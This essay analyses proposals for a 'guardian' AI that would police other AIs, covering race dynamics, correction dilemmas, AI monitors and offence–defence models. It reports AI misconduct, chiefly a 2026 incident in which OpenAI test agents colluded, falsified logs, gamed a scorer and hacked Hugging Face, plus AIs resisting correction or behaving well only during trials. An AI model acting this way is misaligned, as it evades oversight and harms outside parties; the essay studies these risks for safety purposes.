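The triple risk in their title is losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They give several reasons why a race makes war more likely. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. A crisis that moves too fast for people could also tempt states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. And a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China might fight over even without an AI race.

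They also doubt that the two countries are fully racing yet. China does not obviously talk or act as if it is trying to reach superhuman AI first, and the United States has let Nvidia ship some highly capable chips to China. But they fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. An American project to build a guardian with power over China would presumably provoke one much faster.

Their preferred first steps are to cooperate on safety and share alignment methods, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. This would make the leading projects safer, but it would not stop a developer that ignores the advice.

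Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid the race because they see it as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other did. In their illustrative payoffs, a state scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will do the same.

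That threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose racing alone scores 9 and being the only one to hold back scores −20. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a state has to be about 95% sure that the other side will hold back before it does the same. A government that feared a rival's guardian would probably see its payoffs as closer to these, so it would want very good inspections before it held back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

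### A bargain before anyone wins

If states race to build superintelligence, they could still agree in advance on how the winner must treat the loser. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. They argue that both would gain, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of having everything.

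A sure 20% share and a 20% chance of everything give the same share on average, so the argument depends on states disliking risk. If the value of a share grows with its square root, for example, a sure 20% is worth about 45% as much as having everything, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 20% as much. The weaker state would then accept any sure share above 4%, and its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, would accept any above 64%. These minimums add up to 68%, so the two can divide the remaining 32% in a way that leaves both better off. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about the leader, for whom 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie.

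This simple model assumes that one of the two states will win. If p is one side's chance of winning, the amount left to divide is 2p(1−p). That is 50% of everything when the race is even, 32% when the odds are 80 to 20, and under 10% when they are 95 to 5. It is zero once one side has won, because the winner would be giving away part of what it already has and the loser would have nothing to offer in return. The best time to make the deal is therefore while neither side knows who will win.

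Overconfidence could prevent the deal even then. If both states believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64%, and the demands add up to 128%. Rendall and colleagues expect states to disagree about the balance of power because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

The winner also has to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such a promise credible is very challenging, though they think AI could help. One possibility is to build the agreed shares into the guardian's goals and let both sides check those goals before it gains power. This would work only if the checks could show what the guardian would really do and it stayed aligned afterwards.

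The same problem could arise within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. But people who come to expect great power from AI would have less reason to support limits that prevent this, so the country would have to adopt them early.

### Watching, deciding and intervening

Goertzel expected surveillance technology to improve quickly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. He cited the writer David Brin, who argued that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. He responded to the worry that somebody might secretly build a system smarter than the Nanny by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps.

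But people, unlike chimps, would have AI tools of their own. Since the Nanny is not allowed to improve its intelligence rapidly, it has to keep every other AI well below its own level for as long as it rules. Goertzel's reply to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro also depends on this. Omohundro has argued that AIs of almost any kind would seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applies to an AI that must compete with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have none. That answer would fail if an AI of similar ability escaped the Nanny's surveillance.

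AI police that try to predict offences would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose ten million people have the skills to work on advanced AI and a thousand of them would try to build something forbidden. A system that catches 99% of the thousand and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 990 would-be offenders and about 10,000 innocent people. That many false accusations may be acceptable if a flag leads to an inspection, but not if it leads to prison.

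The Nanny's goals also give it wide discretion. It must prevent technologies that threaten its work, which could include encryption or anything else that hides people from surveillance. The rule about majorities is meant to limit this discretion, but people cannot vote on a secret operation in advance, so the Nanny has to predict whether most of them would object. If it predicts that most people would oppose constant surveillance, it cannot do its job. The rule also does not protect a minority whose treatment most people would accept.

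A guardian could also be either proactive or reactive, a distinction Turchin and colleagues attribute to the researcher Daniel Dewey. A proactive guardian prevents other AIs from appearing, by pre-emptive war if necessary, while a reactive one lets them exist and limits the danger from them. A reactive guardian would alarm other countries less, but it would have to cope with AIs that might already be powerful.

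How the guardian gained power also matters. Shutting down an illegal laboratory is police work if governments have agreed to obey the guardian, but it may be an act of war if one country installed the guardian alone and the laboratory is in another country.

### Handing over

Goertzel accepted that people might find a safe design for superhuman AI only 20 years into the Nanny's 200-year term and then have to wait another 180 years. He thought this bearable because life under the Nanny would be pleasant. If they still had no safe design when the term ended, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

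Both cases suggest that a fixed date is a poor trigger for transferring power. A better rule would wait until somebody had shown that the successor was safe, but then either the Nanny or people would have to judge the evidence. The Nanny would be less intelligent than the successor, and people would be less intelligent than both.

The handover also has the same weakness as a bargain between states, because the party that has to keep the promise already holds all the power. Nobody could force the Nanny to give up power, so the handover depends on its goals staying the same for up to two centuries. With AI police, the intelligence service that runs them would have to make the promise, and later governments would also have to keep it.

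## Whether the guardian would stay aligned

Goertzel did not expect the Nanny's goals to change over those two centuries. He thought the saying that power corrupts was about human psychology, not about intelligent systems in general. He argued that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to replace them with selfish ones. He may well be right that a machine needn't share the human desire for power. But his argument assumes that the machine already has the goals its makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for an AI well above human level.

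The circularity objection is that a guardian has to be about as capable as the AIs it polices, so its makers must align a superhuman AI before the guardian can protect anyone from unaligned ones. If they succeed, the guardian is still useful, because it can stop developers who ignore their methods. But if they fail, they have built the kind of AI they wanted to prevent and given it the means to rule the world. The objection is weaker if the guardian only has to stop projects before they finish, because its opponents would then be people rather than a rival superintelligence, though it would still have to outthink those people and their strong AI tools.

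A misaligned guardian would also be harder to stop than most other AIs. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith orders the ways people could lose control of AI by how much power they had already given it. At one extreme, an AI that nobody uses escapes from a secure laboratory and takes over. At the other, AIs already run the companies, courts and armies when they turn against people. A guardian starts close to the second extreme by design. Carlsmith points out that an AI can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if it does most of the security work, and can coerce people more easily if it runs the police.

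### Whether limits make a guardian easier to align

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised the circularity objection to Goertzel's proposal in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). According to a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, they argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI.

In 2011 Goertzel rejected as wholly implausible a stronger claim, that the Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that keeps its friendly goals while rewriting itself. Preserving goals through radical self-improvement raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, and anyone who creates something massively more intelligent than themselves faces uncertainty that he thought almost certainly could not be reduced. The Nanny would avoid much of this because it would not be allowed to change its own intelligence rapidly.

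That is a good reply to the claim he was answering, but Muehlhauser and Salamon could accept all of it. The makers of a Friendly AI have to state its goals precisely, get the AI to adopt them, check that it has, and make sure the goals still produce good behaviour in unforeseen situations. They also have to preserve those goals each time the AI rewrites itself. Limiting self-modification helps mainly with this last problem. That makes the task easier, possibly much easier, but the other problems are also unsolved.

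The limit also needs a definition that settles whether the Nanny is modifying its intelligence when it buys more chips, runs a million copies of itself or trains a cleverer AI as an assistant. A definition that allows all of these would put no real limit on the Nanny's self-improvement, while one that forbids them all might leave it behind the developers it is supposed to police. Even if the limit works, some of the uncertainty about creating a superior mind remains because, by Goertzel's own comparison, people would be like apes checking the design of a human.

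Goertzel conceded that the difficulty would depend on how engineers built the AI. He expected the first advanced systems to have explicit goals that their designers could write down. He thought the problem might be more serious for a close imitation of the human brain, whose designers would understand relatively little of how it worked.

Modern AI has turned out closer to his bad case. Developers train a model on data and rewards and then try to find out what they have made. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Speaking for himself in his Hinton Lectures, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.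 He called the available fixes promising but partial. If he is right, the objection is stronger now than when Muehlhauser and Salamon made it.

On the most hopeful view, people would have to align only the first guardian by themselves. Carlsmith thinks a team should aim for an AI just above the threshold of superintelligence and use its help to make the next one safe, rather than try to plan now for the most powerful AI that could ever exist. If that first AI tried its hardest and reported that it could not find a safe way to go further, people would at least know to stop, and they would be unlikely to have found a way alone.

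This shrinks the problem, but it relies on the first AI giving honest help. An AI with slightly wrong goals could pass them on to its successor, and the people in charge would be relying on its assurance that nothing was wrong. Carlsmith's definition of success also requires less than a guardian needs. A team can meet it even if it solves the alignment problem too late, when a rogue AI is already loose or reckless developers already hold too much of the world's power. A guardian has to be aligned early enough, and with few enough resources, to stop those developers.

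### The dilemma of correction

The first version of a guardian is unlikely to be perfect, so its makers will want a way to correct it. Anyone who can correct the guardian can also take control of it, but if it refuses correction, its first serious error becomes permanent.

Goertzel's Nanny is designed to avoid changing its own goals, so it would tend to refuse when people ask it to change them. Its instruction to keep an open mind means it should listen to them, but it still decides whether they are right. If it took its goal of abolishing involuntary death to mean that nobody may do anything dangerous, it would see a request to relax that rule as a request to let some people die. Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded, and called this a tough problem without a perfect solution.

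A guardian AI may resist changes to its goal without being programmed to. An AI that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if somebody gives it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Goertzel relied on the Nanny's goals staying steady to stop it from becoming selfish, but that steadiness would also make it resist people who tried to correct a mistake.

A guardian that accepts correction creates a different danger, because if it obeys a small group, it concentrates power in that group. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names concentration of power among strong actors as one of three kinds of catastrophe, along with destructive chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AIs. A guardian is supposed to prevent the chaos and any rogue AI that somebody else builds. But if it obeys nobody, a flaw in its goals makes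 it a rogue AI that people cannot remove.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two dangers compare. Suppose a new guardian has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and every five years of correction halve that chance. Suppose also that somebody has a 0.5% chance of seizing permanent control of it in each year that it accepts correction. A guardian that refuses correction from the start then has a 10% chance of permanent failure. One that accepts correction for 50 years has about a 22% chance, nearly all of it from capture. Under these assumptions, the risk is lowest, at about 7%, if the guardian accepts correction for about seven and a half years and then stops.

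With these numbers, some openness to correction is better than none, but it should end. In practice, nobody would know the numbers. The people in charge would have to choose when the guardian stopped accepting their corrections, without knowing whether they had found the last serious flaw, and they would have an obvious motive to keep their power longer.

It might be safer if officials could only switch the guardian off, not give it new goals. Someone who stole the switch then couldn't use the guardian to rule anyone, but could still disable it, which is what somebody building a forbidden AI would want. A waiting period before any change takes effect would give the public time to notice a takeover, but it would also leave a malfunctioning guardian in charge until the period ended. Requiring several parties to agree would make the guardian harder to capture, but it would also delay repairs.

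People may also become unwilling to use an off switch. If a guardian has suppressed dangerous projects for thirty years, switching it off would expose everyone to whatever it was holding back, so people might tolerate a good deal of bad behaviour from it first.

Goertzel advised getting a feel for the Nanny before giving it too much power. A trial with limited power would catch many errors, but it cannot show how an AI behaves once nobody can stop it. An AI able to tell that it was in a trial could also behave well until the trial ended.

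### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. The incident provides some of the most detailed public evidence so far on how capable AIs behave when they can escape supervision and cooperate. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

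*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

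On 8 July some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Within a few hours more than 50 had joined in, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and ran joint projects to fool the automated scorer. On 11 July one of these projects grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, and they seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked. They gained access to the company's servers. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and the attack faded.

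The attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own purposes. Within hours of the first messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they assumed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore broke into an outside company to get around a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. A guardian could do similar damage without hostile goals if it had a strong drive to finish its task and a false belief about what stood in the way.

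Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. Yet of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% quickly joined. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. So the models had some grasp of what their makers wanted, but in most cases that understanding did not control what they did. This matters for the Nanny because its safety depends on good rules governing its behaviour.

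The 90% figure covers only agents already in the group, many of which had spent days trying to cheat. Most of the agents that OpenAI started never joined the exchange, though many may not have found it. The exercises also required breaking into software, and an AI trained to attack computers may behave differently when its task is to write letters. The investigators did not study how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

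Christiano sees the incident as a serious warning about takeover. He argues that it unfolded almost as an attempt to seize power would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. A reader of that post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful for that.

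The simpler explanation of the motive is probably right, but it isn't reassuring. Almost any task is easier with more information, more allies and less interference. A guardian would have to find hidden projects all over the world, so an AI that approached this task the same way would have a reason to break into nearly everything.

The problem goes beyond one faulty experiment. METR has documented 44 incidents in which large companies' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count doesn't show how often agents fail, because it leaves out the far larger number of times they did what people asked. An AI that goes wrong once in a million tasks may be good enough for most purposes, but a guardian controlling the world's robots and computers would need to fail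 much less often.

### AIs that watch other AIs

People could not check a superhuman guardian's every action, so most plans use other AIs to do it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a chain in which people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, that AI checks a more capable one, and so on up to the superintelligence. The chain fails if any link fails, so if each of ten links is 95% reliable and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 60% of the time.

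The watchers also have to be willing to report what they find. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were not told to guard one another, so the incident does not test this directly. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and also expected to benefit from the cheating research. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little left to lose. If AIs make such sacrifices for agents they met a few hours earlier, a developer should not readily assume that they will report one another.

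Influence also spread quickly from a single agent, which became the main organizer and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. A team of guardian AIs might be vulnerable in the same way, since one flawed member that is good at organizing could redirect many sound ones.

A watcher also needs reliable records. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators noticed were small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Sophisticated ones would have been harder to find, so the investigators could not rule out having missed some.

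They faced this problem because they had more than a thousand extremely long records to read in a few days and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They searched for falsified records with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had been running in the experiment. It missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main exchange of messages. Wijk and colleagues attributed this mostly to the complexity of the deception. Nothing suggests that the model was covering for anyone, but an honest guardian that can't understand what it is monitoring is not much better than a disloyal one.

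Whether the watchers expose an attack depends heavily on how a developer combines their reports. Suppose that each watcher has only a 10% chance of reporting an attack by its fellows, and that their decisions are independent. A majority of twenty watchers would almost never raise the alarm, but at least one of them would do so about 88% of the time. A rule that any single report triggers a human investigation could therefore make even mostly disloyal watchers useful. But if each watcher wrongly reports 1% of harmless events, the twenty together will flag about 18% of them, and people would need the time and ability to investigate these false alarms.

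The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the watchers are independent. Twenty copies of one model have had the same training, so the same argument may mislead them all at once, and they would then be little better than one copy. Models from competing companies, trained on different data and for different purposes, would probably make better watchers. But they may still share faults, because the companies use similar methods. If Christiano is right that those methods reward cheating, using a rival company's model as a second watcher will not remove the problem.

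### A guardian that only predicts

Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a proposed guardian meant to avoid the circularity objection by having no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain what it observes, track how uncertain they are, and answer questions with probabilities, but it would not plan or act. Before another AI took an important action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

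In Carlsmith's terms, this would avoid the alignment problem instead of solving it, because nobody would need to build superintelligent agents. He mentions other ways to avoid it, such as building agents that care only about short-term results or faithfully emulating human brains on computers, but warns that these routes might be slower or more expensive. A guardian without goals is attractive because it would have no reason to resist correction or help other AIs.

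It might be hard to build a powerful predictor that has no goals. If training gives a system the goal of answering accurately, it might slant some answers to persuade people to give it more computing power, which would improve its accuracy. If its goal is to answer as many questions as possible, it could steer people towards easy ones. Bengio's design tries to prevent this by not rewarding the system for the effects of its answers. We don't know whether this would work in a superhuman system, but it at least removes an incentive that ordinary training creates.

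The blocking rule has to be very strict when an AI takes many actions. If it permits any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, a billion actions just below that limit could still cause serious harm about a thousand times. Actions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Most of the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident would probably have looked innocent to a filter that judged each one separately. The predictor would therefore have to evaluate whole plans, including those divided among hundreds of agents.

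Even a perfect filter protects people only from AIs that have it installed. It would make a careful developer's own agents safer, and governments could require every legal developer to use one, but somebody building an AI in secret will leave it out. Stopping that AI would require using the predictor to estimate where hidden projects are likely to be or which defence would succeed, and somebody else would have to act on those estimates.

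Holden Karnofsky once suggested something close to this. He thought the first team to build an AI that only computes what people ask of it could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from creating a dangerous AI. This keeps people in charge, but it gives the team power over everyone else. A predictor with no goals will answer a tyrant's questions as accurately as an inspector's, so the proposal settles the dilemma of correction by accepting the full risk of capture.

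People may not stay in charge for long either. A busy official who gets good advice from a machine every day will eventually stop checking it, especially if following the machine protects him from blame. Speed could also push people out, as it has in automated trading, where programs decide within fractions of a second and leave no time for human approval. If a hostile AI forced defenders to respond that quickly, they would be tempted to connect the predictor to software that acts on its answers immediately. The combined system would choose actions in pursuit of a goal, so somebody would have to align it. Aligning it would be easier if the software could do only one thing, such as cut the power to a data centre, but such a guardian could not pursue an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

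## Whether a guardian could defeat a hostile AI

Any guardian may eventually have to fight an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere, because no authority is likely to catch every project before it finishes. Even a guardian that stays aligned could lose. The result depends on each side's capabilities and computing power, and on the offence–defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack.

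### The case that defenders would win

In September 2019, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argued on Facebook that AI could police AI. Parlons Futur, a website, saved the exchange as *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. LeCun said that anyone able to build a superintelligent AI that became a threat could use the same resources to build a second one solely to disable the first. He thought the second would win every time, on the grounds that specialized machines always beat general ones. He added that a very intelligent machine would be large and use a lot of power, making it an easy physical target, and that a virus can kill a person without predicting anything the person does.

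LeCun saw these defenders as police with jurisdiction only over AI systems, and as a last resort. He expected developers to build safeguards into an AI's objectives and to correct those objectives when problems surfaced.

His argument works only if the defender is aligned, has about as much computing power as its opponent, and is built before the hostile AI does serious damage. Stopping a hostile AI must also be a narrow enough task for a specialized AI to excel at.

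The claim about specialists looks doubtful. A chess program can specialize because the rules limit what its opponent can do. A hostile AI could break into a bank, hire people or order materials from a laboratory, and a machine built to stop it would have to understand all of these, which would make it a general machine too. The comparison with viruses also weakens LeCun's case, because a virus is a very simple attacker that can kill a far more intelligent victim, and the guardian would have to defend eight billion people who can catch viruses.

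Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, defended a broader claim in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His main premise is that the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which probably has more than 50 nuclear bombs. Barak thinks it might have ruled the world if it had been moved 200 years into the past, but today it is poor and isolated.

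Barak treats intelligence, roughly, as an amount of computing that people can spend on attack, defence or ordinary business. Armies and police forces now have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI would multiply what both sides can do, so the balance should hold as long as defenders keep enough of the computing. Barak accepts that AI might multiply attack more than defence, but only by some finite factor. He also argues that difficulty grows faster than the size of an attack, so killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. And he doubts that a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding attackers back. Many of the attacks from Pearl Harbor to 9/11 didn't help the people who launched them, and he thinks better calculation would have kept those people from attacking.

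Barak said he was putting his points in their strongest form, without hedges. He agrees that a hostile superintelligence would doom humanity if it were the only one, and that it could do massive harm even if there were others. So he is claiming that humanity would survive, which is a much weaker claim than that hostile AI can be reliably prevented.

North Korea is also a weak example to use in support of a guardian, because nobody has disarmed it. Other states deter it, which works because its leaders can be found and want to stay alive. An AI with copies in a thousand places would be harder to deter because it would have less to fear from an attack.

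### A simple model of the contest

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose AI capability doubles every d months and the guardian is L months ahead of the hostile AI. The guardian is then 2^(L/d) times as capable. A four-month lead with a four-month doubling time gives a factor of 2. If safety measures reduce the guardian's performance by a third (an alignment tax of one third), the factor falls to about 1.33.

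Now suppose attack is easier than defence, so the guardian needs more capability than the hostile AI to hold it off. The hostile AI now wins if the guardian needs more than 1.33 times its capability. If the guardian needs three times as much, it must have a lead of nearly nine months. If the hostile AI is a stolen copy of the guardian with its safety measures removed, the guardian has no lead and only two thirds of its opponent's capability, so it loses even when attack and defence are equally easy.

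Goertzel's Nanny could also lose its lead because it is not allowed to raise its own intelligence quickly. With these numbers, a rival that kept improving would catch up with it in less than two months.

The factor of 1.33 grows if the guardian has a hundred times as much computing power as the hostile AI. It becomes 133 if capability rises in proportion to computing power, and about 13 if capability rises only with the square root. Either would outweigh a fairly large advantage for the attacker. This calculation illustrates Barak's argument, which gives a good reason to expect that a guardian running on most of the world's data centres would win a long struggle over money, machines or territory against an AI hiding on stolen computers.

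But the hostile AI may not need a long struggle. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A hostile AI with little hardware would have far fewer copies than the guardian, but each copy could be just as clever. Barnett also cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a system that now takes a thousand times as much computing as a secret group owns would come within the group's reach in 20 months to a little over six years. The guardian would have improved too, so the group wouldn't have caught up, but it might still have reached the level at which an AI can do irreparable harm.

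A large advantage helps much less if the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of an attack succeeding equals the attacker's share of the two sides' combined strength. If the guardian is a hundred times as strong, each attack has about a 1% chance, and after 70 attacks the odds are about even that at least one has succeeded. If the guardian is a thousand times as strong, the attacker needs about 700 attempts to reach the same odds. That is very good protection if each attempt takes a laboratory and six months of work, but hardly any if it takes a few seconds of computing.

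It also matters whether a failed attack gives the attacker away. Barak quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson as saying that burglars stay out of your house because of the alarm, not the lock. Barak was writing about people who misuse AI models, but the point applies here too. If each failed attack in the 1% example gives the guardian a 20% chance of finding and destroying the attacker, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is only about 5%. But if the AI has many copies, the guardian has to find all of them, including those that have stayed inactive and so haven't revealed themselves.

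### Using the attacker's own strategy

A more theoretical reason to think aligned AIs could compete with hostile ones comes from a mathematical proof called strategy-stealing. It shows that in some symmetrical games, the player who moves second has no sure way to win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Provided an extra move never hurts, both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

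Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies the idea to AI. Whatever plan an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the future, people with aligned AIs and similar resources could follow a matching plan. If that is right, unaligned AIs that begin with 1% of the world's resources should end up with roughly 1% of the influence, however clever their plans are. Christiano offered this as a crude approximation. It depends on the two sides being alike in every way that matters, and they differ in several:

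- People need food, air and healthy bodies. A hostile AI that could survive without people might release a plague, and a guardian can't protect anyone by releasing another.
- A hostile AI can put everything it has into growth. People want to spend some of their wealth now, and they want their guardian to obey the law while it competes.
- A guardian that accepts correction has to explain itself and wait for approval. An opponent that answers to nobody can act at once.
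- Many of the people who own the other 99% may not compete at all, because they don't believe there is a threat or have other things to do.
- Some attackers want destruction, not influence. There is no matching plan for that.

The third difference is uncomfortable because it is a cost of the very thing that makes a guardian safe to have.

Even if the two sides were exactly alike, the assumption would protect only the aligned side's share of resources. An economy can absorb the loss of 1% of its resources to a hostile AI, but whether people can survive it depends on what the AI can do with that 1%. Biological weapons are the example that worries people most.

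### Engineered viruses

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cult member asking a superintelligent AI for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, evades vaccines and, like Covid, can be passed on by people without symptoms. He then goes through the obvious objections.

Nobody knows whether such a virus is possible, but each of its properties already exists in some virus, and in the 2000s scientists accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse. Developers train their AIs to refuse requests for help making such a virus, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. Some people have also wanted to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its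 leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons.

Nielsen concludes that simple offensive technologies can be very difficult to defend against, and that attack and defence need not be equally hard. Because his evidence comes from the history of nuclear weapons rather than from epidemics, it establishes that a severe imbalance can exist, but not how large the imbalance is for disease.

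The reply Nielsen respects most is that institutions would step in. They could control the equipment for making genetic material, screen orders for dangerous sequences and investigate suspects, with help from superintelligent AIs. Barak would add that if aligned AIs dominate, they should discover a dangerous technology before anyone else does, leaving time to prepare. He also points to the pandemic, when governments mobilized quickly and enforced harsh restrictions. Nielsen accepts that fixing problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, but doubts that it will keep working if capability jumps faster than institutions can adapt.

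The case of Aum Shinrikyo partly supports both men. The cult had scientists and a great deal of sarin, yet it killed dozens of people, not millions, which fits Barak's view that mass killing is hard. But if the cult mainly lacked competence, then it was held back by a lack of intelligence, which AI could supply. That would contradict Barak's claim that intelligence is not what generally limits attackers.

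Speed is a separate problem for the guardian. If 100 people catch an engineered virus, infections double every three days and nobody takes precautions, about 100,000 people will have caught it after a month and about 100 million after two. A superhuman AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and people would have to administer them. Masks and air filters work against a virus that nobody has seen before, but only if people already have them. So the guardian's best chance is to stop the virus before its release, at the companies that make genetic material to order. Most of that work is inspecting people and laboratories, and very little of it involves fighting another AI.

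### When defenders got the strongest model first

Defences that worked at the moment of attack would be extremely valuable. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that they would protect people from unaligned AI, from rogue states and criminals with obedient AI, and even from AI that anyone could download. Computer security offers the best evidence so far on whether a head start can produce such defences.

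In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Instead, it gave the model to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair software flaws before attackers had a similar model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* reported that Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak.

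The model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. By late May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In a separate scan, the model searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the findings from that scan that the model rated serious, and more than 90% were real.

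Repairs have been much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to a copy of its public count posted on the security site Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs. The repaired share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws awaiting repair nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450. At the average pace of those five months, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

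*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a bleaker picture. Anthropic says its models have found 37,966 flaws, but VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That is about 0.6%, though the comparison is unfair because the larger number includes thousands of findings that nobody has yet checked or reported. More worryingly, Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 after September, while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes.

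Some reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of them and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for anyone to check its results. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

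Anthropic's *glasswing initial update* explains that the industry normally keeps a new flaw private for 90 days, so public counts lag behind the actual work. This delay accounts for some of the gap in May but little of the gap in November. The larger cause is a shortage of people to check reports and write patches. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

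The shortage isn't universal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version. Businesses using a related Anthropic product repaired more than 2,100 in three weeks. Organizations with paid staff and authority over their own code can apparently keep up, while a volunteer who receives 45 reports from a stranger's AI often can't. A guardian that could only send reports would face the same backlog. A guardian with the power to rewrite everybody's software could work much faster, but one bad repair could break all of that software.

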